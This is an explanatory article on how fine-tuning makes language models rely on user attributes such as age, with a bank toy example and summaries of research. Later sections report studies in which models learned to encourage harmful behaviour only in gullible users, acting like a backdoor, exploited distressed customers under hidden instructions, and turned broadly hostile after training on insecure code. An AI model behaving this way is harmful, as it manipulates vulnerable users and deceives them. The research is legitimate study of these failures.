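# Testing fine-tuned language models for spurious correlations between user attributes and outputs

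## What it means for a model to rely on a user attribute

A large language model learns to write by predicting text from a very large, general collection. Developers then adapt it to a job, such as customer service or maths tutoring, by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, preferences or feedback. The base model is the model just before fine-tuning. The examples often come from records of how people did the job earlier, and these records contain patterns that nobody meant to teach, including some that involve user attributes. A user attribute is a fact about the user or their situation that the prompt states or implies, such as age, gender, dialect, location or role. If the replies in the training set differ between old and young customers, the fine-tuned model may start to answer differently by age, whether or not age is relevant to the request.

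Suppose a bank fine-tunes an assistant on 10,000 replies to customers. Every reply ends in either "apply online" or "see an adviser". The right ending depends only on whether the question is complex, and complex questions go to an adviser. Half the customers are over 60, and 90% of their questions are complex, compared with 10% of the younger customers' questions.

| | Complex: "see an adviser" | Simple: "apply online" |
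|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 4,500 | 500 |
| 60 or under | 500 | 4,500 |

Every one of these replies is correct, and the bank's staff treated nobody unfairly. Yet a rule that ignores the question and sends older customers to an adviser and younger ones to the website gets 9,000 of the 10,000 right. On cases where complexity is unrelated to age and half the questions are complex, the same rule is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The age rule and the correct rule give different answers on only 1,000 training examples, the simple questions from older customers and the complex questions from younger ones. These are called conflict cases because the attribute and the task point to different answers. The model can learn the age rule, or some mixture of the two, because age is an easy signal that is mostly right.

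### How the attribute reaches the model

A model can respond to an attribute only if the input contains some trace of it. The wording that carries this trace is the cue. Some cues state the attribute directly, as when a customer writes "I am 67". A name is less precise because it can hint at several attributes at once. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that *María Quispe* signals both ethnicity and social status. When they put Chilean names in front of identical requests for advice, most effects on three models were small. In employment advice, though, GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names, and Qwen-2.5 to users with low-status names.

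Users can also reveal attributes unintentionally through dialect and phrasing. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used real conversations with people from different groups instead of stated identities, and found that models' answers to medical, legal, salary and other questions differed between groups. The company running an assistant can also write the attribute into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's first message. Across six commercial models, *Position is Power* (2025) generally found larger differences in negative sentiment when the system prompt rather than the user's message identified the audience. An audit that puts the age only in the user's message could therefore miss an effect that appears when the bank's software puts it in the system prompt.

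Many chatbots also have a memory feature that keeps notes about a user between conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request, and 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. Stored facts can alter answers that have nothing to do with the user. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models' emotional understanding with questions about other people, while a profile of the user was in the system prompt. Scores changed significantly for 11 of the 15 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 90.9% of questions correctly with no profile, 80.1% with the profile of a privileged user and 77.4% with that of a disadvantaged one.

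A model's claims about a user may also be wrong. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a person and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the person were based on a stereotype or had no basis. Some of the tasks, such as describing the user's apartment, are hard to do without inventing details, but a system that saves such claims will later treat them as facts.

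*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models infer user attributes from questions that contain no cue a human reader would recognise. It gave 18 models 212 neutral questions from six areas of life, such as "How do I improve my credit score?" The prompt asked each model to reason about who might have written the question and then to fill in five attributes, each with two options: gender (male or female), race (white or Black), income (low or high), location (urban or rural) and education (low or high). The main measure, the response rate, is the share of questions for which the model names a value instead of abstaining. Since the questions contain no evidence of these attributes, the ideal rate is zero.

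GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every user attribute, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Qwen2.5-72B mostly abstained on race and gender but guessed the education level of more than 95% of the questioners. The guesses leaned heavily towards male, white, high-income, urban and highly educated.

These rates come from a prompt that asks outright for a guess and doesn't list "unknown" as an option. A high rate shows that a model will guess when told to, and in which direction, but not that it makes the same guess when someone only wants help with a credit score. When Panda and colleagues told the models to answer "Unknown" unless the question held clear clues, guesses about gender and race almost vanished. To check whether the guesses affect ordinary answers, they also compared each plain answer from three models with versions written for a man and for a woman. The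 plain answer was slightly closer to the version that matched the model's guess. For GPT-4.1 Mini, on questions where it had guessed "male", the average distance was 0.93 to the version for a man and 0.96 to the version for a woman. This is consistent with the guess having a small influence on the answer, but the same pattern would appear if the topic pushed both the guess and the wording in the same direction.

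Longer text gives a model more evidence about the user, but how much more depends on the text. In *Language Models Model Us*, GPT-3.5 used about 300 words from a dating profile to identify the writer's gender correctly 86% of the time and the writer's age, in two bands, 66% of the time. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that scripted chats about stereotyped foods and hobbies shifted models' internal representation of the user, for some groups even when the user had stated a different identity. Real chats seem to reveal less. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model than GPT-3.5, to profile the people behind 7,481 real conversations. The model did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

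In the bank's case, a model that is poor at guessing customers' ages can still learn the spurious correlation. If older customers tend to mention branches and passbooks, fine-tuning can teach the model to respond to those words with "see an adviser", even if it doesn't represent anyone's age.

### Spurious correlation and reliance

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and chance or some third factor produces the pattern. Machine learning uses the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, analysed an initial sample of 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because a person doing the task would not use it, or because it caused harm. One of these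 objections can apply when another does not. If the bank's older customers continue to ask harder questions, the age rule will still score 90% on new data, but it will also still send a pensioner with a simple question to an appointment she does not need.

A spurious correlation is an association in the training data between a feature and the desired output that does not hold, or should not count, where the model is used. Deciding what should not count is partly a judgement about the application, and Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, also leave that judgement to the analyst. They describe two ways an association can arise without any causal link. The first is confounding, where a common cause affects both sides. For example, books might attract both cheerful reviewers and readers who click "helpful", which ties positive reviews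 to helpful ones. The second is selection, where the way the data is collected creates the association. A bank would create one by taking its older customers' questions from the advice desk and its younger customers' questions from the app.

Reliance, by contrast, is a property of the model. A model relies on an attribute if its output changes because the attribute changes, with the task held fixed. Veitch and colleagues give a formal version of its absence, which they call counterfactual invariance. Write *Z* for the attribute, *X*(*z*) for the input that would have occurred had *Z* taken the value *z*, and *f* for the model. Then *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

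*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′,

leaving aside cases of probability zero. Read literally, *X*(*z*′) is whatever the same customer would have asked at a different age, and that might have been an easier question. Reliance is narrower: the question stays as it is and only the cue changes. With a chatbot, an auditor can write both versions and compare the replies, which is the idea of the swap test.

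### Association, group gap and causal effect

People may say that "the answers depend on age" to describe any of three different facts, and treating evidence for one as evidence for another causes much confusion.

In the bank's records, 90% of older customers and 10% of younger ones got "see an adviser", so the association exists in the data before any training. A feature can be informative in this way even though changing it would not change the right answer, and *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) derives this situation from confounding. A model trained on such data may or may not come to rely on the feature.

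The group gap is the difference between the model's average outputs for two groups. The causal effect is how the reply changes when only the age changes. Three imaginary assistants show how much these can differ. Assistant A identifies complex questions perfectly and ignores age. Assistant B uses the age rule. Assistant C sends older customers to an adviser for loan questions and to the website for savings questions, and does the reverse for younger customers. Half the questions are about loans and half are about savings, in both age groups and among both simple and complex questions.

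| Assistant | Share sent to an adviser: over 60 / 60 or under | Group gap | Replies that change when only age changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complexity only | 90% / 10% | 80 points | 0% |
| B: age only | 100% / 0% | 100 points | 100% |
| C: age, in opposite directions | 50% / 50% | 0 points | 100% |

Assistant A has a very large gap between the two groups but does not rely on age, because the gap comes entirely from the questions. Age affects every reply Assistant C gives, even though C has no gap. Comparing only questions with the same right ending shows that A's gap is harmless, because A treats the two groups identically within each kind of question. This comparison does not reveal C's reliance on age, because C still sends half of each group to an adviser. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows more generally that invariance implies certain statistical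 independences between output and attribute, but that finding those independences does not indicate how close a model is to being invariant.

Real conversations produce gaps like assistant A's. Neplenbroek and colleagues appended the same questions about salary, law, medicine, benefits and politics to thousands of real chats and compared the answers across groups of users. Many differences were statistically significant, but nearly all were tiny. Recommended salaries differed by at most about $571 between the most distinct groups, compared with as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier chat predicted the answers far better than demographics did. Chats about job hunting led to lower salary figures, and younger users talked about job hunting more often, which helps to explain why they got slightly lower figures. The gap may still matter because younger users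 do get lower figures, but a remedy aimed at age would not address its cause, which is the topic of the chat.

### When using the attribute is right

A model is sometimes right to rely on a user attribute. Reliance is appropriate when changing the attribute, with everything else in the request held fixed, changes the correct answer. For example, a user of 80 who asks how much of a sleeping drug to take should often get a lower figure than a user of 30, because older bodies clear many drugs more slowly. Age should not affect which of the two endings the bank's assistant gives, because complexity alone determines the correct one. Whether reliance is appropriate depends on the task as well as the attribute, so the same assistant would be right to use age when a customer asks about an account that only people over 60 may open.

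A test that counts every difference as bias will penalise a model for correctly adjusting a dose to the user. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classed 32 as built on the assumption that groups should get the same treatment. Their own suite of 16,000 questions pairs cases that call for different treatment with cases that call for equal treatment. In one, a clothing shop bans headwear, and the correct answer depends on American law, which requires the shop to accommodate a hijab but not a baseball cap. The suite scores a model on recognising relevant differences and on not treating groups differently without reason. These questions concern groups described in the text rather than the user, but tests of user attributes also need to score both kinds of error.

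Some of the suite's questions have factual answers and others depend on values. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) left out the factual half because a model may answer those questions wrongly just because it lacks the knowledge. On questions that depend on values, people can disagree about which answer is correct. One practical approach is to check for such disagreement beforehand. Fang and colleagues had nine annotators look for test items whose answer might reasonably vary with the user's background, and dropped every item that at least 20% of them flagged.

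The words that reveal an attribute may also carry useful information. Abeliuk and colleagues note that a user who mentions being "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm" signals high status, but the job is also a fair reason to give different career advice. Names raise a similar problem. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, think it reasonable for a chatbot to use a stored name to greet the user or fill in a form. They see arguments for and against adapting answers to the gender or ethnicity a name suggests, since names are unreliable evidence of either but some users might prefer the adapted answer.

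### The user and the person in the prompt

The words "aged 67" in a prompt may describe the user or someone else. A bank customer may write them about herself, but if a bank employee pastes her file into the assistant and asks for a recommendation, the user is the employee. Eloundou and colleagues distinguish first-person fairness, which is fairness towards the user, from third-person fairness, which is fairness towards people whom the system ranks or assesses. Much of the older research on bias concerns third-person fairness, with models screening CVs or judging loan applications.

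A model's outputs may correlate with the attributes of a person described in the prompt or with those of the user, and evidence about the first correlation is only indirect evidence about the second. Abeliuk and colleagues write that a score on one kind of audit "does not stand in" for a score on the other. A model might never mark down a woman's job application and still give female users vaguer career advice. A test that did not involve demographics provides direct evidence that the user's role matters. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 60 disputes in which the researchers varied which side the user called "mine". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaned strongly towards the user's side in all 60, and GPT-4.1 leaned the same way by a large margin on average, although the substance of the two positions had not changed.

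Studies of how models treat people described in text are still useful because they show that an attribute mentioned in text can change a model's output, and that training can strengthen or weaken this effect. But to learn whether the bank's assistant treats its own customers differently by age, an auditor has to run tests in which the customer is the user.

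## How fine-tuning makes a model rely on a user attribute

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step, the training software takes a few examples and computes the loss, a measure of how little probability the model gave to the desired replies. It then computes the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. This calculation doesn't take into account why a reply is right unless the text includes the reason.

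Suppose a customer who mentions that she is 67 asks the bank's assistant a complex question, and the recorded reply ends in "see an adviser". Her message activates some signals inside the model that are associated with old age and others that are associated with complexity. Strengthening the link from either set of signals to "see an adviser" makes the recorded reply more probable, so the training step strengthens both links. The reply was correct only because the question was complex, but this example can't show that, because it doesn't include the bank's answer to the same question from a customer of 30. Of the 10,000 records, only the 1,000 conflict cases provide evidence that separates age from complexity.

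### How much of the loss an age rule removes

A model with just two weights is enough to show the arithmetic. Let *c* be +1 for a complex question and −1 for a simple one, and let *a* be +1 for a customer over 60 and −1 for a younger one. The model computes a score

*s* = *uc* + *va*,

where *u* is the weight on complexity and *v* the weight on age, and gives "see an adviser" the probability 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)). Both weights start at zero, so each ending has a probability of 50% and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 per reply. The first gradient pushes *u* upwards with a force of 0.5. It pushes *v* upwards with a force of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, because age agrees with the right ending in 90% of the records and disagrees in 10%. Age thus gets a push 80% as strong as complexity does, although it had no influence on any of the replies.

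Suppose the model learns to use only age. The best it can do is give "see an adviser" a probability of 90% for older customers and 10% for younger ones. This cuts the share of wrong endings from half to a tenth, and the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33. The conflict cases, a tenth of the data, now account for 71% of the remaining loss. But the push towards complexity, the correct rule, has dropped from 0.5 to 0.18, because the age rule already gives 9,000 replies a high probability and learning complexity would improve them little.

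Further training partly repairs this toy model. Complexity fits every record, so its weight *u* keeps growing, while the age weight *v* settles at 1.1, half the 2.2 it would be if the model used age alone. Complexity then decides the ending on clearly complex or clearly simple questions. On a borderline question, with *c* near zero, the model sends older customers to an adviser 75% of the time and younger customers 25% of the time. A test with only clear-cut questions would find almost no reliance on age.

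### Which rule the model learns first

The two weights above get equally clear inputs, which rarely happens in a real network. Some features are much easier to pick up than others, and Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the spurious one to come first. Write *β*ₛ for the strength of the spurious feature, *β*꜀ for the strength of the feature that determines the right answer, and *α* for the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the right answer. The spurious feature comes first if

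*β*ₛ(2*α* − 1) > *β*꜀.

In the bank's records, the correlation strength *α* is 0.9, so the bracket equals 0.8, and the model learns age first if age is more than 1.25 times as strong as complexity. If *α* were 0.6, age would have to be more than five times as strong.

When the condition holds, the expected loss for a stretch early in training is below ln 2 on ordinary examples and above it on conflict cases, so the model does worse on conflict cases than a coin toss would. Fazla and Hashemi prove this for a simplified kind of network and treat the two strengths as unknowns, so the condition explains the order of learning but can't predict it for a particular model. They also followed an image classifier as it learned to tell land birds from water birds in pictures where the background usually matches the bird. The background alone came to determine the classifier's output much sooner than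 the bird did.

How strongly a model relies on a user attribute depends partly on how simple the attribute is to detect. A single phrase can reveal a customer's age, whereas the complexity of a question may depend on how several facts combine. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study an extreme version of this contrast in a small two-layer network. The right answer depends on whether two inputs are equal or different, so neither input alone carries any information about it, while a third input usually matches the answer. They prove that the network learns the third input first and exponentially fast, and that this hinders it from learning the true rule. If the share of conflict cases, where the third input doesn't match the answer, tends to zero as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary examples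 and to 0% on conflict cases. This happens with about as much data as would be enough to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

Conflict cases make up a fixed tenth of the bank's data. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence on training with a fixed share of such cases. It suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the spurious feature in a separate group of units, much as the toy model keeps half of its age weight.

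### What the conflict cases can correct

A model that follows the age rule still has a high loss on 1,000 replies, and further training will reduce that loss. The model may learn what makes a question complex, or it may memorise the exceptions.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) compare the two in a simulation where the spurious feature has the bank's correlation strength, 90%, and is easier to learn than the true one. When the examples had no individual details, the model first learned the spurious feature, then learned the true rule from the conflict cases. When each example also carried its own random noise, the model used it to recognise the conflict cases one by one. The training loss fell to zero in both versions, but in the noisy one this left no error to push the model towards the true rule, and it failed on new conflict cases. Bayat and colleagues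 prove that, with enough such noise, a linear model's predictions on new examples follow the spurious attribute.

Customers' messages contain many details, such as names, branches and typing errors, that a model could also use to memorise individual examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small set of units inside a network. These units strongly affect accuracy on the conflict cases in the training set but have very little effect on accuracy on the other examples.

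*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) proposes that large networks tend towards the solution that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. If the model can identify complexity reliably from the text, it should therefore learn the correct rule, based on complexity, which has no exceptions, rather than the age rule, which has 1,000. But if the wording makes complexity unclear in 20% of the questions and the model guesses wrong on all of those, the complexity rule leaves 2,000 replies to memorise, and training would favour the age rule. On this hypothesis, a model is likely to rely on a user attribute when the cue for the attribute is clear and the information needed for the correct rule is hard to identify from the text.

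High average accuracy can hide the problem. Bayat and colleagues report that a classifier trained in the standard way on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, was 95.6% accurate overall but 47.2% accurate on the group where it did worst. The correlation here is between attributes of people in pictures, and the classifier was trained until it fitted its data closely. The effect may well be weaker in fine-tuned language models, because fine-tuning often takes only a few passes over the data and so leaves less opportunity to memorise it.

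### When more data helps

The amount of data also affects which rule wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule *p* has a fixed cost *L*(*p*), the number of bits it takes to write the rule down, and a cost *D*(*p*) for every example, the extra bits needed because the rule predicts imperfectly. With *N* examples the total is

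*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*).

A simple shortcut takes fewer bits to describe than the true rule, but more bits to encode each example. The true rule gives the shorter total description once the number of examples, *N*, exceeds the difference in bits needed to describe the two rules divided by the difference in bits per example.

In the bank's case, the age rule requires 0.47 bits per reply and the complexity rule requires none. If the complexity rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down (an invented figure), it becomes the better description after about 2,100 replies. With a correlation strength of 99%, the age rule requires only 0.08 bits per reply, so the complexity rule becomes better only after about 12,400 replies. The comparison shows why a stronger correlation takes so much more data to overcome.

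More data can also do harm. Suppose the bank's branches have different habits about when to refer a customer, and the style of a message hints at the branch. With enough records, a model could learn to infer the branch and imitate its habits, and would then make mistakes when a new branch opened. Marty and colleagues therefore expect models to learn the robust rule within a range of dataset sizes, a simple shortcut below that range, and a complicated one above it. They found the predicted switches in small networks trained on coloured handwritten digits. Their account also allows the difficulty of learning a rule to depend on what the learner already knows, so a base model that already represents a writer's age can learn an age rule easily.

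### Feature strength in a language model

Researchers have measured how much these head starts matter by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on texts in which two features always occur together. In one test, every passage of computer code had Spanish text and every passage of ordinary prose was in English. The model learned to sort the passages into two classes with neutral labels. The researchers then gave it conflict cases, Spanish prose and English code, and its answers followed the language.

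The experimenters ran such contests among 37 features and gave each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating. The difference between two scores predicts which feature the model will follow and by how wide a margin. The scores correctly predicted the winner in 92% of the pairs that had not been used to compute them. Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest. The presence of lies or flattery was among the weakest, and when lies clearly lost to another feature, making them more blatant seldom changed the result.

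None of the 37 features was a user attribute, although some, such as formal style and the language of the text, can be cues to one. By analogy, a dialect that appears in every sentence of a message could be a stronger cue than one mention of the user's age. The analogy has limits, because a single inserted word or symbol could also be strong in fine-tuning, even when it barely changed the model's average internal activity.

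The ratings do not explain every outcome. When two features were close in strength, the model sometimes learned a different one in a second training run on the same data. Reversing the correlation also occasionally changed which feature the model learned. A model trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. The experimenters found no explanation for this.

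In these experiments the two features coincided in every training example, so the data did not favour either. Adding conflict cases with the intended label made the model rely more on the intended feature. The number of conflict cases mattered more than their share of the data, which is somewhat encouraging for the bank, whose records contain 1,000 of them. Stating in the prompt what the model should judge usually helped too. For the bank, this would mean telling the assistant during fine-tuning that the ending depends on the complexity of the question.

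### How a trait spreads to unrelated prompts

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, trace spurious correlations to how somebody chose or produced the data. This curation process is a common cause of the task that the examples teach and some incidental trait of the examples, such as a tone or a political slant. The task and the trait always occur together in the dataset, and the gradient from each example contains a part that teaches the task and a part that teaches the trait.

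The main illustration Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give is an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on computer code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, the request that produced the training code had described a malicious programmer hiding the flaws, so every example was written as such a person would write it. When Betley and colleagues instead presented the insecure code as teaching material, the effect did not appear. The task was the same but the framing differed, which is good evidence that the framing matters.

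To explain the spread, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe a language model as a mixture of personas, or characters in whose voice it can write. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*,

P(*y* | *x*) = Σₚ P(*y* | *x*, *p*) P(*p* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the personas *p*. The first factor is the probability that persona *p* would give the reply, and the second is the weight of that persona for this prompt. In the base model, the weights depend on the prompt: a question about software security calls up an engineer's voice and a child's question calls up a teacher's. Every fine-tuning example makes persona *S* more probable. Since no example shows the model a prompt on which *S* would be wrong, nothing confines the change to the topic of the training data, and the weight of *S* goes up for other prompts too.

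The equation is true of any model described this way. The explanation depends on the further claim that fine-tuning raises the weight of *S* across all prompts, and that claim needs evidence. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment on a model with 32 billion parameters, a judge model rated 59.1% of the answers to general questions as misaligned. After they removed incoherent answers, the figure was 4.0%, so a coherent malicious persona did spread, but much less than the first figure suggests.

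They also tested a trait found in ordinary human writing. They took a collection of Reddit posts about personal finance and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on all 2,385 posts that GPT-4o had classed as right-leaning, plus 1,022 neutral ones. The probability of a right-leaning response on political topics unrelated to finance, such as immigration and gun control, rose from 0.336 to 0.473. These figures compare the model before and after fine-tuning, so some of the rise could come from the general style of Reddit. The quality of the model's financial advice fell from 1.69 to 0.77 on a five-point scale.

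### From a global shift to reliance on the user

A model relies on a user attribute only if the weight of a persona depends on that attribute. If the weight of *S* goes up equally for old and young customers, both groups get different answers from before, but changing a customer's age still does not change the answer. The relevant quantity therefore becomes P(*p* | *x*, *a*), where *a* is the age given in the prompt.

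The earlier selection example, in which older customers' questions came from the advice desk and younger customers' from the app, would produce such a dependence if advice-desk staff prefer to invite people in and app staff prefer to send links. The channel is then a common cause of the customer's age and the voice of the reply. Suppose that, for a borderline question, replies in the advice-desk voice recommend seeing an adviser 80% of the time and replies in the app voice do so 20% of the time, and that the base model gives the two voices equal weight.

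| | Weight of the advice-desk voice: over 60 / 60 or under | "See an adviser": over 60 / 60 or under |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| After a global shift | 90% / 90% | 74% / 74% |
| After a shift that depends on age | 90% / 10% | 74% / 26% |

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model reveals both shifts, but changing the customer's age reveals only the one in the last row. If the persona account is right, a shift that depends on age could also spread, giving older customers the advice-desk voice on questions that the fine-tuning data didn't cover. This remains a prediction because Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested only global traits.

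### Preferences that carry the user's aims

Many developers fine-tune on judgements of replies instead of model replies to copy. A person compares two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer fits a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score *r*, usually on the assumption that

P(*y* preferred to *y*′) = *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′)),

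where *σ* is the function 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) that turned a score into a probability in the toy model. Further training then steers the language model towards replies with high scores.

When the same people write the prompts and judge the replies, a user attribute can influence both. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of a medical chatbot used by doctors and laypeople. Doctors ask more questions about rare conditions, and they prefer detailed, technical answers. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices could learn to favor technical answers to any question about a rare condition. A patient who has just received a rare diagnosis would then get an answer written for a specialist. This can happen even if all the preferences in the data are sincere, because the model attributes the doctors' preference to the type of question they ask.

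To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset in which some people had judged replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The first group had written ordinary requests, and the second had written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. An extended version of the dataset adds artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness. This let the researchers vary the share of training examples in which the judge's aim matched the kind of prompt. A share of 0.5 means the two are unrelated, and 1.0 means the aim determines the kind of prompt. Each training set had 30,000 examples, and the reward model received the judge's aim as an input.

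| Share of training examples in which aim and prompt match | Accuracy on new matching examples | Accuracy on new conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 62.5% | 58.4% |
| 0.9 | 64.2% | 55.9% |
| 1.0 | 64.1% | 54.9% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the model's advantage over guessing on conflict cases fell by about half, from 10 points to 4.9. Its accuracy on matching examples rose, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would have mistaken the confounding for progress. The researchers also trained a redesigned model to discard information about the kind of prompt. At 0.9, it did better than the plain model on conflict cases, with 58.9% accuracy. At 1.0, the training data contained no conflict cases for it to learn from, and it did slightly worse than the plain model, with 53.5%.

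The experiment used small reward models on top of a language model with fixed weights, and the "attribute" was an aim that the experimenters had recorded, unrelated to demographics. It shows that confounding can distort a reward model, but not how much of that distortion a language model would pick up from it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a case involving the user's language in a working product, a chatbot for social conversation that was repeatedly fine-tuned. The chatbot tended to answer in English when people wrote in Hindi, and its developers found that their reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. They collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and added fine-tuning examples drawn from the failures. On a deliberately difficult test, the rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Because the developers made several changes at once,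 it is uncertain how much the reward model contributed to the problem.

### Training on feedback from the users themselves

A developer can also train directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give during ordinary use. The person rating the response is then the same person who wrote the message, so any cue in the message about how that person gives ratings can help the model earn a higher reward. Paid annotators, by contrast, usually rate conversations that reveal nothing about them.

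Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users drawn to something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rated the chatbot highly for encouraging the harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded sound advice. A background text described each user's character and portrayed gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

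Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and still gave the rest appropriate advice. The same trained model gave opposite kinds of answer when two nearly identical descriptions differed in the user's character. Williams and colleagues got the same result when the descriptions did not call the gameable users gullible, so the model could rely on other differences between the groups.

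A simplified calculation shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable approve only of encouragement, and everyone else approves only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, while one that gives everyone encouragement gets 2%. A model that adapts to the user's character gets 100%. Approval can rise above 98% only if the model relies on this attribute, so training keeps pushing it to do so even after it reaches 98%.

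In the bank's problem, age was a poor substitute for complexity, and the age rule had a high loss on the conflict cases. Here, the user's character does predict which reply will earn the reward. More data of the same kind would confirm the rule, and testing on held-out data would not expose the fault, because the reward itself is wrong. The correlation is spurious only because a person's gullibility should not determine whether a therapist encourages drug use.

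When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language. The benchmarks missed the change because they contain few prompts with the relevant cues, and the model behaves normally without those cues. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, although here no attacker planted it.

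The users and their ratings were simulated, mostly by another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the therapy conversations lasted a single turn. The experiment shows what a model learns in training if some users give such ratings and their messages reveal who they are. It doesn't measure how common such users are. In real deployments, a model of user feedback can fail to predict what users do. For the twelfth version of the chatbot in *CharacterFlywheel*, the reward model fitted to user traffic scored the new version higher in more than 70% of comparisons, but engagement went down. The developers treated this as overfitting to the reward model. The replies also contained unusually many emoji, which was a global shift in style with no sign that it targeted particular users.

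More recent evidence about targeting comes from models that had no special training for it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to steer the customer towards whichever of two options the model did not recommend without the instruction. Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, for example "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". The researchers counted how often the reply used the customer's situation as a reason to take the company's option, and compared how much the instruction raised that rate in each version.

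Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or financial strain in this way. Across the nine open models, a plain instruction raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. But exploitation was 3.4 points lower for customers who said they understood little about the subject than for those who claimed to know it well, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. GPT-6.1-sol hardly followed the hidden instruction.

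Here the system prompt causes the reliance, so the result does not replicate the training experiment of Williams and colleagues. It is still evidence about how easily training could produce the same behaviour. Many current models can already tailor a sales pitch to what a customer reveals about herself. If a bank fine-tuned its assistant with a reward for completed sales, the training would only have to make that behaviour more frequent.

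## Checking the training data before fine-tuning

A developer can look for spurious correlations before fine-tuning. Reading the training examples one by one and removing the bad ones would not help at the bank, because all 10,000 replies are correct. The correlation with age can be seen only by comparing records.

### Why reading examples one at a time fails

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested what such a review can miss. They had a language model write 1,000 questions and answers about farming and animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. A judge model checked each answer for misalignment, meaning conflict with human values and norms, and the researchers removed those that failed, generally under 1%. They fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the rest and asked them 1,000 questions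 about gender equality among people. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards.

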